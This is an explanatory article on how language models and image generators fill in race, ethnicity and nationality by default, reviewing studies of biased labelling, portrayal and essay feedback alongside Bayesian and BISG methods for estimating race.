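# How language models assign national and ethnic categories by default, and how the defaults favour dominant groups

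## What a default category is

A default category is the national, racial or ethnic group that a language model assigns to a person, or assumes without saying so, when its input does not make clear which group the person belongs to. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Social scientists increasingly use these models to read thousands of documents and record information about each, which research assistants used to do by hand. Defaults matter a good deal in this work because a guess that would go unnoticed in a single chat can be repeated across thousands of documents and recorded as data.

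In a hypothetical study, a sociologist asks a model to record the ethnicity of each owner in 10,000 newspaper articles about people who started small businesses. Some articles state it, but most do not. One, for example, reports that Karen Miller opened a bakery in Ohio, and gives her age and the price of her bread. When an article does not state the owner's ethnicity, four different defaults can enter the data, and a model can show any one of them without the others.

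### Four defaults in one task

A language model may write "White" next to Miller's name when Miller's race is unspecified. This is a **default label**, which records an unspecified person as a member of the dominant group, the one that holds most institutional power in a society. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of bias in language models and the Global South, gives an example. Given only the name of Sioux McKenna, a South African education researcher, ChatGPT wrote a story that placed the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in to her own account, the same prompt produced a researcher in the South African town of Makhanda, drinking rooibos tea. *Insidious by Design* interprets this as ChatGPT taking the name for racially unmarked and defaulting to whiteness, but one story is too little evidence for that conclusion. The Manhattan apartment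 is evidence of a default nationality and only indirect evidence of a default race, and "Sioux", which is also the name of a Native American people, may have prompted the American setting.

Alternatively, the model leaves Miller's entry blank but writes "Somali American" for a baker whose article mentions a childhood in Mogadishu. Each entry is defensible on its own, but across the whole file, the ethnicity column identifies minorities while members of the dominant group appear to have no ethnicity. This **default silence** differs from even-handed abstention, in which a model answers "unknown" for anyone whose ethnicity the article leaves open. Under default silence, a White owner gets a blank even if the article mentions Norwegian grandparents.

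If the articles come from São Paulo and the model sorts the owners into White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, the problem is the list itself. A **default scheme** applies one country's categories everywhere, and critics tie it to methodological nationalism, the habit of treating the nation-state as the natural unit for describing society. The US list also changes within the US. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the Census Bureau first asks people whether they are of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin, then separately asks their race. Federal standards from 2024 merge the two questions and add a Middle Eastern or North African category, according to *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024), a brief from KFF, a US health policy organisation. A Lebanese American baker therefore falls under "White" on the older list but has a separate category on the newer one.

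The sociologist might also ask whether the article describes its subject in an offensive way. The answer doesn't record an ethnicity, but it depends on whose sense of offence the model reproduces. A **default viewpoint** is a judgement that follows one group's unstated standards. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) looked for one in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It compared the labels that models gave when the prompt assigned them no identity with the spread of labels from human annotators in each demographic group. All the base models, which had gone through only the first stage of training, matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones. So did most of the instruction-tuned models, which had been trained further to follow requests. On the study's measure of alignment, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047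 for instruction-tuned ones, while gaps by gender stayed below 0.01. The racial gaps shrank when the study corrected for differing numbers of annotators, but the ordering of the groups mostly stayed the same. Scoring the models against a single "correct" label for each text would have missed this pattern, because a single label hides disagreement between groups.

### How a model produces a label

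A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score $z_i$ for every token that could come next. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A selection rule picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and the process repeats. The label "White" is the continuation this process selected. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the label then depends on that text as well. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the article contains the answer. If the instructions allow "not stated", that phrase becomes a possible answer alongside the names of the groups. If they don't, the sociologist is in effect asking the model to guess when the article doesn't contain the answer.

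The spreadsheet records a hard label, meaning a single category with no measure of uncertainty. Suppose the model's probabilities for Miller's article are 0.55 for White, 0.20 for Black, 0.15 for Hispanic and 0.10 for Asian. If these are accurate, which is a generous assumption, about 550 of 1,000 owners with articles just like Miller's would be White. A rule that always takes the most probable label records all 1,000 as White, so it mislabels about 450 people, all of them from minorities. Keeping the four probabilities would preserve the correct totals, which is why BISG, the standard US method for estimating race from surname, address and the base rates of groups in the population, reports probabilities.

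The probability that a particular word comes next (a token probability) may differ from the probability that a person belongs to a group, given the evidence (a posterior probability). A researcher has to check that the two agree before treating one as the other.

### Marked and unmarked

The vocabulary for describing such defaults comes from linguistics. In the 1930s Nikolai Trubetzkoy, of the Prague School, studied pairs of speech sounds in which one member has a feature that the other lacks. The vocal cords vibrate for *d* but not for *t*, so *d* is the marked member of the pair and *t* the unmarked one. At the end of a word, German speakers pronounce both as the unmarked sound, so *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) both end in *t*.

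Roman Jakobson carried the idea from sounds to grammar and meaning. According to the linguist Joan Bybee in *Markedness*, Jakobson held that an unmarked form can mean either that the distinction is irrelevant or the opposite of the marked form. A *poetess* must be a woman, whereas *poet* can cover both sexes or mean only a man, depending on the sentence. The blank beside Karen Miller's name is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the article gives no ethnicity, or it may mean "nothing unusual here, so White", and the spreadsheet doesn't show which. Default silence can become a default label if someone analysing the file treats the blanks as the majority.

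Joseph Greenberg showed in the 1960s that unmarked forms tend to be the frequent ones (singular nouns outnumber plurals by about three to one in Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts). Bybee also complains that linguists have since stretched "unmarked" until it often means little more than "normal" or "expected", and some would rather drop the term. The ambiguity causes serious problems with social categories, because "White is unmarked" can mean two things that need different evidence. It can mean that most people in some body of text are White, or that writers mention a person's race when it is anything else.

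In *Marked and Unmarked*, the sociologist Wayne Brekhus (2024) describes how scholars extended the idea of marking from language to society. The linguist Linda Waugh argued in 1982 that the logic of marking also governs social pairs such as blackness and whiteness, or homosexuality and heterosexuality. Brekhus brought this idea into sociology and illustrates it with Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The Scarlet Letter*. Hester Prynne's neighbours make her wear an "A" for adulteress, but none of them has to wear "ML" for "marital loyalist".

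*Sociology of the unmarked* (Brekhus 1998) argues that sociologists had the same habit. American sociology gave most of its attention to what was uncommon or politically salient, although the unmarked makes up the vast majority of social life, and this reinforced the marking of those categories. The article proposes three remedies. Researchers can focus on the unnamed category, describe every category in equal detail, or move between vantage points. Describing every category may correct the imbalance in sociology, but it can also cause a language model to assign default labels. Miller's article, for example, doesn't state an ethnicity, so a model told to fill in every category would have to invent one.

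Scholars of whiteness borrowed the distinction between marked and unmarked categories. In *White Noise*, Trechter and Bucholtz (2001) describe whiteness as the usually unmarked term in a series of unequal pairs, such as white and black or Anglo and Latino, and attribute its power to that status. Whether a category is unmarked, however, depends on the setting and the people in it. In their examples, whiteness becomes visible and audible when Lakhota Sioux speakers comment on white intrusions into their world, and in a California high school where nerds count as too white to be cool.

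Researchers disagree about how invisible whiteness is to white people. *An empirical assessment of whiteness theory* (2009) used a national survey to test the idea and found, as the theory predicts, that white Americans were less aware of privilege than members of racial minorities. The evidence on identity is more mixed. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, covering survey research by Joe Gerteis and colleagues, reported that 37% of white respondents called their racial identity very important, against about 72% of Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. The gap is large, but 37% is still a substantial share for an identity described as invisible. *Deny, Distance, or Dismantle?* rejects the invisibility thesis and argues that white Americans frequently see themselves as racial actors. The dispute matters less for language models than one might expect, because models learn from what people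 write, and a reporter who is conscious of being white can still leave the word out of a story about a white baker.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) uses the concept of markedness to test two image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. It gives them strictly neutral prompts and measures the gender, race and skin tone of the people in the resulting pictures. An image generator cannot leave these traits unspecified, because a picture has to show somebody.

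### "American", "White" and the terms between them

The best-known evidence that people carry such a default comes from *American = White?* (Devos and Banaji, 2005), which reports six studies of how strongly people connect African, Asian and White Americans with the category "American". Participants endorsed egalitarian principles when asked. According to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, 135 students also rated how American each group was on a scale from 1 to 7. They were told to think of US citizens who were born and lived in the country, and they rated White Americans highest, Black Americans next and Asian Americans last.

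Five of the six studies used implicit measures, which infer an association from how people perform on quick sorting tasks rather than from what they say. All five found that African and Asian Americans were less associated with "American" than White Americans were. In two of them, participants explicitly rated a minority as *more* American than White Americans, but the implicit measure showed the opposite. Asian American participants also showed the effect, while African American participants did not, so belonging to a minority does not reliably prevent it. *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates* (2025) later linked the association to behaviour, at least in aggregate. It found that an implicit stereotype of White people as American and Asian people as foreign predicted anti-immigrant voting by US county across 18 ballot initiatives.

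A model that reads "an American dentist" and records "White" makes the same unsupported inference from nationality to race. Four terms need to be kept distinct here.

- **Race**, in KFF's definition, is a social and political category based mainly on physical characteristics such as skin colour. "Black" is an example.
- **Ethnicity** rests mainly on culture, language and history. "Hispanic" is an example, and under the older US standards a Hispanic person could be of any race.
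- **Nationality**, in law, is a bond of allegiance between a person and a state. People born in American Samoa have US nationality without US citizenship, a case set out in the US State Department's *Certificates of Non Citizen Nationality*.
- **Citizenship** is full legal membership of a state. A Yoruba woman from Lagos who naturalises in the United States gains US citizenship, and her race and ethnicity stay as they were.

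Actual usage is less consistent than the list. The UN Statistics Division notes that censuses sometimes identify ethnic groups by "ethnic nationality", meaning a country or area of origin as distinct from citizenship. Soviet internal passports had a line for nationality that recorded one Soviet citizen as Ukrainian and another as Jewish. A researcher who asks a model for people's "nationality" without defining the term may get citizenship for some and ancestry for others.

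The dominant group need not be the majority. White South Africans were a minority throughout apartheid, but they controlled the government, the courts and most of the land. The difference is easy to miss in US data, where White people are both the largest group and the one with most institutional power. A model that labels Karen Miller "White" in an article from Ohio may be defaulting to the largest group or to the most powerful one, and articles from Johannesburg could help distinguish the two. The Manhattan apartment in *Insidious by Design* is suggestive because Americans make up only about 4% of the world's people, so a default to New York does not reflect a global majority.

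### Two kinds of harm

A default can harm people through how it portrays them. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had language models describe themselves while playing people from different demographic groups, and collected the words characteristic of each group. For Asian women these included "petite", "delicate" and "almondshaped"; for Asian men, "martial" and "respect". Such descriptions harm members of a marked group by reducing them to examples of it, even though no one loses a loan or a job because one of these texts uses the word "delicate".

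Harm can also come from the unequal distribution of resources or errors. The label "White" is not demeaning to the 450 mislabelled business owners, but all the errors fall on minorities, and a policy study that used the file would undercount their businesses.

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured a harm of this second sort in ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. A participant simulated by the researchers drew a chip from the same urn and announced its colour, and the model rated that participant's reliability from 0 to 1. A reliability of one half makes the report worthless, because an announcement of "red" is then equally likely from either urn. The researchers varied only the description of the participant. With no description,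 the models discarded the report in 13% of sessions. The figure was 17% when the prompt described a white elementary-school boy and 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy. The models treated the white boy much like an undescribed participant, which is direct evidence that "white" was an unmarked category for them.

The cost of discarding reports has a simple form. If a model declines to assess a participant in a share $\pi$ of sessions, and assigns an average reliability $d$ in the rest, that participant's overall reliability falls by

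$$\Delta = \pi\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The widest gap between the study's racial descriptions was in one configuration, where the models declined 46% of the time for Black participants and 9% for white ones. If $d$ were 0.8 for both, the Black participant would lose 0.138 and the white participant 0.027. When the models did assess Black participants, they gave them slightly more trust. Audits commonly drop refusals, and one that did so here would report a small bias in favour of Black participants, even though the models discarded their evidence most often.

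## The view that defaults make the dominant group the norm

Critics argue that a model that names every group except the dominant one repeats a social ranking, because it presents members of the dominant group as people in general and everyone else as a particular kind of person. For example, a model might fill in a spreadsheet with "Somali American" for one baker and leave that field blank for Karen Miller. Better fact-checking would not answer the objection, since every entry may be accurate.

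### From omission to harm

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) starts from Waugh's observation that US texts usually refer to White people without mentioning race but often label others. Leaving out the label conveys information only because the labelling is selective. If a newspaper reports the arrest of "a man" on Monday and "a Somali man" on Tuesday, readers who know the paper's habits can infer that the first man was probably White.

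Once a text has named someone's group, it tends to base the rest of the description on that group. A character without a label can be shy, good at chess or late for work, while a labelled one has a heritage and obstacles to overcome. Cheng and colleagues call this essentialism, which means defining people by a small, fixed set of traits that supposedly belong to their group. Positive descriptions can do this as easily as negative ones. In the researchers' tests, GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women, which implies that independence is notable in a woman.

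Critics rely mostly on psychology research to argue that the way models portray groups causes harm. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, cite research in which US-born Asian Americans and Latinos who felt treated as foreigners reported lower life satisfaction and more symptoms of depression. They also cite a study in which people who more strongly associated "American" with being White were less willing to hire Asian Americans for national security jobs. These studies concern how people treat each other. A model's output could plausibly have similar effects, but none of the tests below measured harm to readers.

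### Two early tests

Wolfe and Caliskan examined CLIP, SLIP and BLIP, three models that link images with text. They used the Chicago Face Database, a set of 597 portraits of volunteers recruited in the United States who had stated their own race or ethnicity. The researchers showed BLIP each portrait and asked, "Is this person an American?" The answer was yes for 96.7% of White people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latinos and 2.8% of Asian people.

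The researchers then asked BLIP which state the person lived in. It named a US state for every White person but answered "China" for 53% of Asian people. It placed about 91% of Latinos in California or New York yet called only 61% of them American, so living in the US was apparently not enough for BLIP to call someone American.

BLIP also generated captions for the portraits. The captions never mentioned the race of a White person, but they mentioned race for 13% to 37% of Asian people and 2% to 18% of Black people, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. When they mentioned race, they usually described Black people as "African American" but described Asian people as "Asian", never "Asian American".

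In another of their experiments, an image generator guided by CLIP altered each portrait to match the words "an American person". It brightened Black people's skin by 35%, but it also brightened White people's by almost 16%. Part of the change was therefore unrelated to the race of the person in the portrait, which makes the experiment less persuasive than it looks.

A later test of CLIP suggests that the default is a matter of degree. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP matched White faces more closely with "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a white person". The phrase without a race was the closer match for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces in three image collections. In two of the collections, it was the closer match for a clearly smaller share of faces from the other groups tested, which supports the claim that White was the least marked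 race. But in the third collection the racial label was the closer match for two thirds of White faces, which would not happen if White were entirely unmarked.

*Marked Personas* studied the second step, portrayal. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 (in December 2022) and GPT-4 (in May 2023) for 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. The researchers then looked for words significantly more common in descriptions of a marked group than in those of White people or men.

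The words typical of White characters were mostly plain descriptions of appearance, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Those for several other groups included "culture", "heritage", "traditional" and "proud", and "resilience" was especially common in descriptions of Black women. Hardly any of these words are negative. An earlier study had given the same request to Black and White Americans, and Cheng and colleagues compared both sets of texts with published lists of stereotypes. The models used words from the lists at a higher rate than people did, but only flattering ones such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a wider range. In the models' stories, the only distinctive words for White or male characters, apart from the labels themselves, were neutral ones like "town" and "shop", while women of colour were "determined" and "worked hard".

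This test can't show which group the models assume when a prompt gives no label. The researchers decided in advance that "White" and "man" were the unmarked categories, and every prompt stated the character's race, including for White characters, so the results show only how the models responded to a label.

### Who gets the leading role

Evan Shieh and colleagues studied roles rather than words, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 to generate 500,000 very short stories about school, work and relationships. Half the prompts involved no difference in power, and the other half paired a powerful character with a dependent one, such as a star student who tutors a struggling classmate. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) report in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* that the stories tended either to underrepresent racial,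 gender and sexual minorities relative to their share in the US census or to give them the dependent role.

Nguyen, Shieh and colleagues searched the same stories for nationality. In the stories with unequal roles, the dependent character had a nationality other than American 8,919 times and the powerful character 145 times, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Italy accounted for 42% of the powerful cases, and in nearly all of those someone of Italian descent was teaching a friend or partner to cook. No powerful character had an African nationality.

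The prompts produced a good part of this striking ratio. A typical one asked for a story about "an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient in need". The American already has the powerful role, so a foreigner can enter the story only as the patient, unless the doctor is given a second nationality. Even a model with no tendency to rank nationalities would produce a lopsided count from such prompts.

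The prompts explain less about *which* foreigners appeared in which dependent role. When the researchers grouped countries by the roles their characters played, India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine fell together, and 59% of their characters were new employees whom an American software developer was mentoring. Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and four other countries formed another group, in which 58% were patients under an American doctor's care. To measure the variety within a group, the researchers used entropy:

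$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group's characters who have role $i$. The quantity $2^H$ can be read as the number of equally common roles that would give the same variety. Out of 150 possible roles, it comes to about 7 for the Indian group and 19 for a group that includes France, Germany, Japan and Brazil, whose characters were mostly friends and romantic partners. This fits the critics' account of flat portrayals for poorer countries, with an exception. A group containing China, Mexico and Venezuela had the most variety of all, equivalent to about 25 roles, although many of these were still subordinate ones, such as a pupil struggling in a language class.

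A second experiment addressed the problem with the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano write 1,500 stories for each of 195 countries, this time with someone from that country in the powerful role. Characters of another nationality became rare, appearing in only 172 of the 292,500 stories. They were always the dependent character, which suggests that the model gives foreigners the weaker role whichever country the powerful character comes from.

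The United States still stood out. It accounted for 21 of the 172 stories. Those 21 were 1.4% of all stories with an American lead, while the equivalent share for the other countries combined was 0.05%. This gap is better evidence for the critics than the ratio of 61.5, because every country was equally likely to be the lead character's, but it rests on 21 stories from one small model.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that switching models made little difference, since the 1.4% is close to the 1.8% of the original 500,000 stories that had a dependent foreigner. However, only half of those 500,000 stories had a dependent role to fill. About 3.6% of that half had a dependent foreigner, so the change of model may have mattered.

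Characters were still stereotyped when they had the lead role. The phrases most distinctive of stories from poorer countries included "bustling market" and "mango tree", while those from richer countries included "final exam" and "star student". In one story, the powerful character is an Afghan insurance salesman who works in a Kabul marketplace where "insurance was a foreign concept to many".

### The same essay from a different student

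Stories are hard to judge because they have no correct version. Comments on a school essay are easier to compare, since the essay can stay the same while the description of the student changes. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models to comment, as a teacher would, on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade pupils. Some prompts gave no information about the student, while others added a single sentence, such as "The student is White" or "The student is Asian".

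When the prompt described the student as Black, words like "powerful", "perspective" and "systemic" appeared more often in the comments, and words like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" appeared less often. When the prompt described the student as Hispanic, the models focused on English grammar and spelling, even though the essay was the same. They more often told White students to avoid the first person and support their claims with facts.

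The harm is more concrete here than in the stories. A student who is told that her perspective is powerful, but not that her second paragraph lacks evidence, has less to guide her revision. Tan and colleagues connect this to research on human teachers, some of whom withhold criticism from minority students for fear of seeming racist. No student revised an essay in this experiment, so the harm to learning is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result.

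The study also bears on which race the models treat as the default. For each group, the researchers listed the twenty words that most distinguished feedback for that group from feedback for White students, then measured how often those words appeared under each description. The table gives the study's estimates as approximate shares of all the words counted.

| Word list | No race given | "White" | The group itself |
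|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The figures in the last column are high partly because the researchers chose words that were more common there than in feedback for White students. The method did not determine where the comments with no race given would fall, and they fall close to those for White students. Telling a model that a student is White changes its comments only slightly, much as describing a boy as white made little difference in the urn experiment by Arnold and colleagues. Still, any mention of race, including "White", prompted some extra talk of identity.

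When the prompt contained only a name such as Lakisha or Juan, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. A tool given only the name on an essay would probably show less of this pattern than one with access to school records.

### Pictures of nobody in particular

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* audited image generators using prompts that didn't include even a name. In January 2026 it collected 3,200 pictures from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". Software classified 96.4% of the people in them as White. It classified no one in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian, while in GPT's it classified 38 people as Black and 6 as Asian.

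The two systems shared a racial default but had opposite defaults for gender. Gemini produced women 94% of the time, and GPT produced men 71% of the time. If a dominant group always became the norm, both should have favoured men. The audit suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier male bias, but it has no direct evidence of this.

The 96.4% figure also depends on the classifier, which could have a default of its own. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures showed people with skin of type III or IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to grade skin from I (palest) to VI (darkest). A human viewer might have classified some of these people differently than the classifier did. The classification of GPT's pictures is less doubtful, since about nine in ten showed skin of the two palest types.

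Many commercial image generators have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before drawing anything, a step that most users never see. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to this step. They submitted prompts for 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", first with no country and then for 31 combinations of language and place. They collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026.

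They turned each rewritten prompt into a vector $e$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored each place $c$ by its distance from the version with no country:

$$1 - \cos(e_{\text{none}}, e_c).$$

A score of 0 means naming the country made no measurable difference. The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. So when a user asks for a living room without naming a country, the rewritten prompt is closest to the one for an American living room.

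For many other places, the rewriting added the same few props whatever the subject, such as pyramids and hieroglyphs for Egypt and sombreros and cactuses for Mexico. To test whether these additions affected the pictures, the researchers gave original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking countries to two image generators that do no rewriting. Kangaroos were distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs were distinctive of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because bindis and dhotis appeared even with the original wording.

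These results complicate the critics' account. Urman and colleagues stress that a high score is not harmful in itself, since a living room in Finland *should* look different from one in Ohio. The scores also don't follow any obvious ranking of power. Finland had some of the highest, up to 0.47, and Switzerland had the most repeated props (alps, chalets, fondue), yet both countries are rich and mostly white. The scores seem to reflect distance from the United States more than a racial hierarchy. Language may also contribute, because the comparison prompts were in English and the Finnish ones were not.

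### Ranking or frequency?

The main objection to this view is that a model may only be reproducing the frequencies in its training data. If most of the people in that data are White Americans, a White American is the most likely person to appear when the prompt does not specify nationality or ethnicity. This may be a reasonable guess, but the first question is whether frequencies can explain the results.

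BLIP labelled 97% of White faces American but only 3% of Asian faces, and no single population has frequencies that match both figures. Most Asian people and most white people live outside the United States, so on world figures BLIP should have labelled most faces in both groups as not American. On US figures, it should have labelled nearly everyone American.

Wolfe and Caliskan answer the objection differently. They had the models pick the portraits that best matched "someone who lives in" each US state, and the models generally chose Black and Asian faces more often than those groups' share of the state's population would predict. They conclude that the models had not simply learned the census. But the pool contained equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White faces, so picking at random would have made a quarter of the choices Asian, far above the Asian share of almost any state. Random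 choice could therefore explain the excess, and the contrast between 97% and 3% is the stronger argument.

White people are a majority in the United States but far less than 96% of its population, so the image generators' output does not simply match the population. Frequencies could still be the source of the default if the generators turn a majority into a near-certainty, like the rule that labelled all 1,000 business owners White when only 550 were. The objection would then be right about the source, but the pictures still show far fewer Black and Asian people than the frequencies would justify.

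South Africa is a useful test of whether a model's defaults follow population or historical dominance, because the dominant group under apartheid was a minority. When a prompt doesn't specify a South African character's race, defaults that followed population would make the character Black, while defaults that treated the historically dominant group as the norm would make the character white.

For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and a colleague, Nompilo Tshuma, collected 96 stories between September 2025 and February 2026 by giving ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings with each of twelve names. Characters with Black African names typically lived in or near townships, the segregated districts that apartheid created, and worried about money and their families' sacrifices, while characters with Afrikaner men's names had plans. In ChatGPT's stories, Mthokozisi Sithole whispers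 encouragement to himself in isiZulu before facing the day, and Schalk has a timetable for the coming months that ends with joining the engineering society.

McKenna and Tshuma considered the name Jo-Anne Mitchell racially ambiguous, but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok wrote her warm, hopeful stories without money troubles. These were closer to the stories for McKenna's own name than to those for Black African names. In one of the openings, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification, which gave the models a clue to the country. McKenna and Tshuma tentatively conclude that "racialisation by absence is as structurally significant as racialisation by presence".

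This is a lot to rest on one name in an exploratory study. Jo-Anne's happy home also fits another of its findings, that female characters of every race got feelings and family where male ones got careers. And an English-sounding name is itself evidence about race. Suppose that 7% of South Africans are white and that the name is 50 times as common among them as among everyone else (an invented figure). The odds that a Jo-Anne Mitchell is white are then

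$$\frac{7}{93} \times 50 \approx 3.8,$$

or a probability of about 79%. A model that knew the South African census perfectly could still write her as white. Frequencies might explain the township stories too, because townships remain mostly Black and mostly poor.

A better test would leave out the name, ask for a story about "a South African student" and record whom the model invents. Even if most of the students were white, a version of the objection would still apply. A model learns from text rather than population figures, and white South Africans may well appear in English-language text far more often than their share of the population would suggest. McKenna and Tshuma attribute the patterns they found to training text dominated by English-language writing from richer countries. If they are right, the model is repeating both how often groups appear in text and how they rank, since a group's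 power affects how often people write about it and how many of the writers belong to it. To separate the two, researchers would have to count the people in the training text, which the companies behind these chatbots do not publish.

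## The view that a majority default is a reasonable guess

Anyone guessing the race of a randomly chosen American is most likely to be right with "White." On this view, a model that fills a gap with the majority category is making the same reasonable guess, and the label implies nothing about who counts as normal. A second, practical argument is that researchers who lack people's own reports of their race need some estimate to measure racial inequality.

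### The argument from base rates

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person belongs to group $R$, given evidence $E$:

$$\Pr(R \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(E \mid R)\,\Pr(R)}{\sum_r \Pr(E \mid r)\,\Pr(r)}$$

Here $\Pr(R)$ is the group's base rate, and $\Pr(E \mid R)$ is how common such evidence is among its members. If the evidence is Karen Miller's age and the price of her bread, and these are equally common among bakers of every race, the evidence terms cancel and the posterior probability equals the base rate. The label $r$ is wrong with probability $1 - \Pr(r \mid E)$, so choosing the most probable group produces the fewest errors. When the evidence does little to distinguish the groups, that is the largest group.

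A model could weigh every clue correctly and still write "White" beside many names that are more typical of Black people. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives 2020 census figures in which 57.8% of the US population was White and 12.1% Black, so the odds of White against Black were about 4.8 to 1. A first name twice as common among Black Americans as among White Americans only halves those odds, to 2.4 to 1.

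### Why researchers need an estimate

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, checks lenders for discrimination. Its *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains that the law generally bars auto lenders and most other non-mortgage lenders from asking about an applicant's race. The rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also removes data that regulators could use to detect it. Most US states, including California, also do not collect race at voter registration, so *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a case study of Los Angeles, had to estimate voters' race.

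A $98 million settlement between the US government and Ally Financial over racially biased lending rested partly on such estimates of race (Greengard and Gelman, 2023, *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*). Missing or poor data can also hide harm. According to *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research*, poor ethnicity records in Scotland's health service masked a 68% higher COVID-19 risk among White Gypsy/Travellers. Anyone who objects to guessing has to weigh that objection against inequalities that would otherwise go unmeasured.

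### How BISG combines a surname and an address

Both the CFPB and the Los Angeles study used BISG. The method treats a person's surname $S$ and place of residence $G$ as the evidence in Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(R \mid S, G) \propto \Pr(S, G \mid R)\,\Pr(R)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the researcher calculates the right-hand side for each race and divides by the total. BISG then assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race, which allows $\Pr(S, G \mid R)$ to split into $\Pr(S \mid R)\Pr(G \mid R)$. Since $\Pr(S \mid R)\Pr(R)$ equals $\Pr(R \mid S)\Pr(S)$, and $\Pr(S)$ is the same for every race, the formula becomes

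$$\Pr(R \mid S, G) \propto \Pr(R \mid S)\,\Pr(G \mid R).$$

The first term is the racial mix of people with the surname. For example, 73% of Smiths on the census list that the CFPB used were White. The second term is the share of each race's national population that lives in the place, which is easy to confuse with the racial mix of the place itself.

Bayes' rule doesn't support a habit of picking the majority whenever a clue looks inconclusive. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and one of them lives in a neighbourhood with 1,900 White and 1,200 Black residents. The neighbourhood contains about 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its figure for the neighbourhood gives $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ for White and $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$ for Black, so this resident is Black with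 probability two thirds. "Black" is the better guess even though most people with the surname and most people in the neighbourhood are White, because each clue shows a much higher Black share than the national base rate, and the two together outweigh it.

The independence assumption is often false. Greengard and Gelman point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. To isolate the effect of the assumption, they ran BISG on Florida's voter file with exact values for every other input. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. In a separate test, adjusting the estimates to match known totals cut the average error in Florida from 10% to 4%.

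BISG also has a majority default. The Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns only for surnames with at least 100 holders, which leaves out about 10% of the population. For a missing surname, most versions of BISG substitute the national racial mix, which cancels out of the formula, so the estimate depends only on the racial mix of the neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai found that this affects 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters in Florida and North Carolina, compared with 6–11% of White voters. Someone with a rare Vietnamese surname in a mostly White area would be classified as probably White, even though the surname is highly informative to anyone familiar with Vietnamese names.

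### Accuracy and fair counts

Suppose a researcher has a list of 100 people with the 60/40 surname and no addresses for them. Labelling all of them White gets 60 right, and no rule based on the surname alone can be expected to do better, but the resulting dataset records no one as Black.

A researcher could instead draw each label at random, with a 60% chance of White. On average, the researcher would label 40 people Black, the correct number, but only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the labels would be right.

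| Rule | Labels correct | Black people counted | Black people labelled White | White people labelled Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Random draw (average) | 52 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Keep the probabilities | no labels | 40 | none | none |

All three rules start from the same correct probabilities, so better probabilities would not fix the first rule. All of its errors fall on the smaller group, as they did with the 1,000 business owners, so a researcher who needs counts should add up the probabilities instead.

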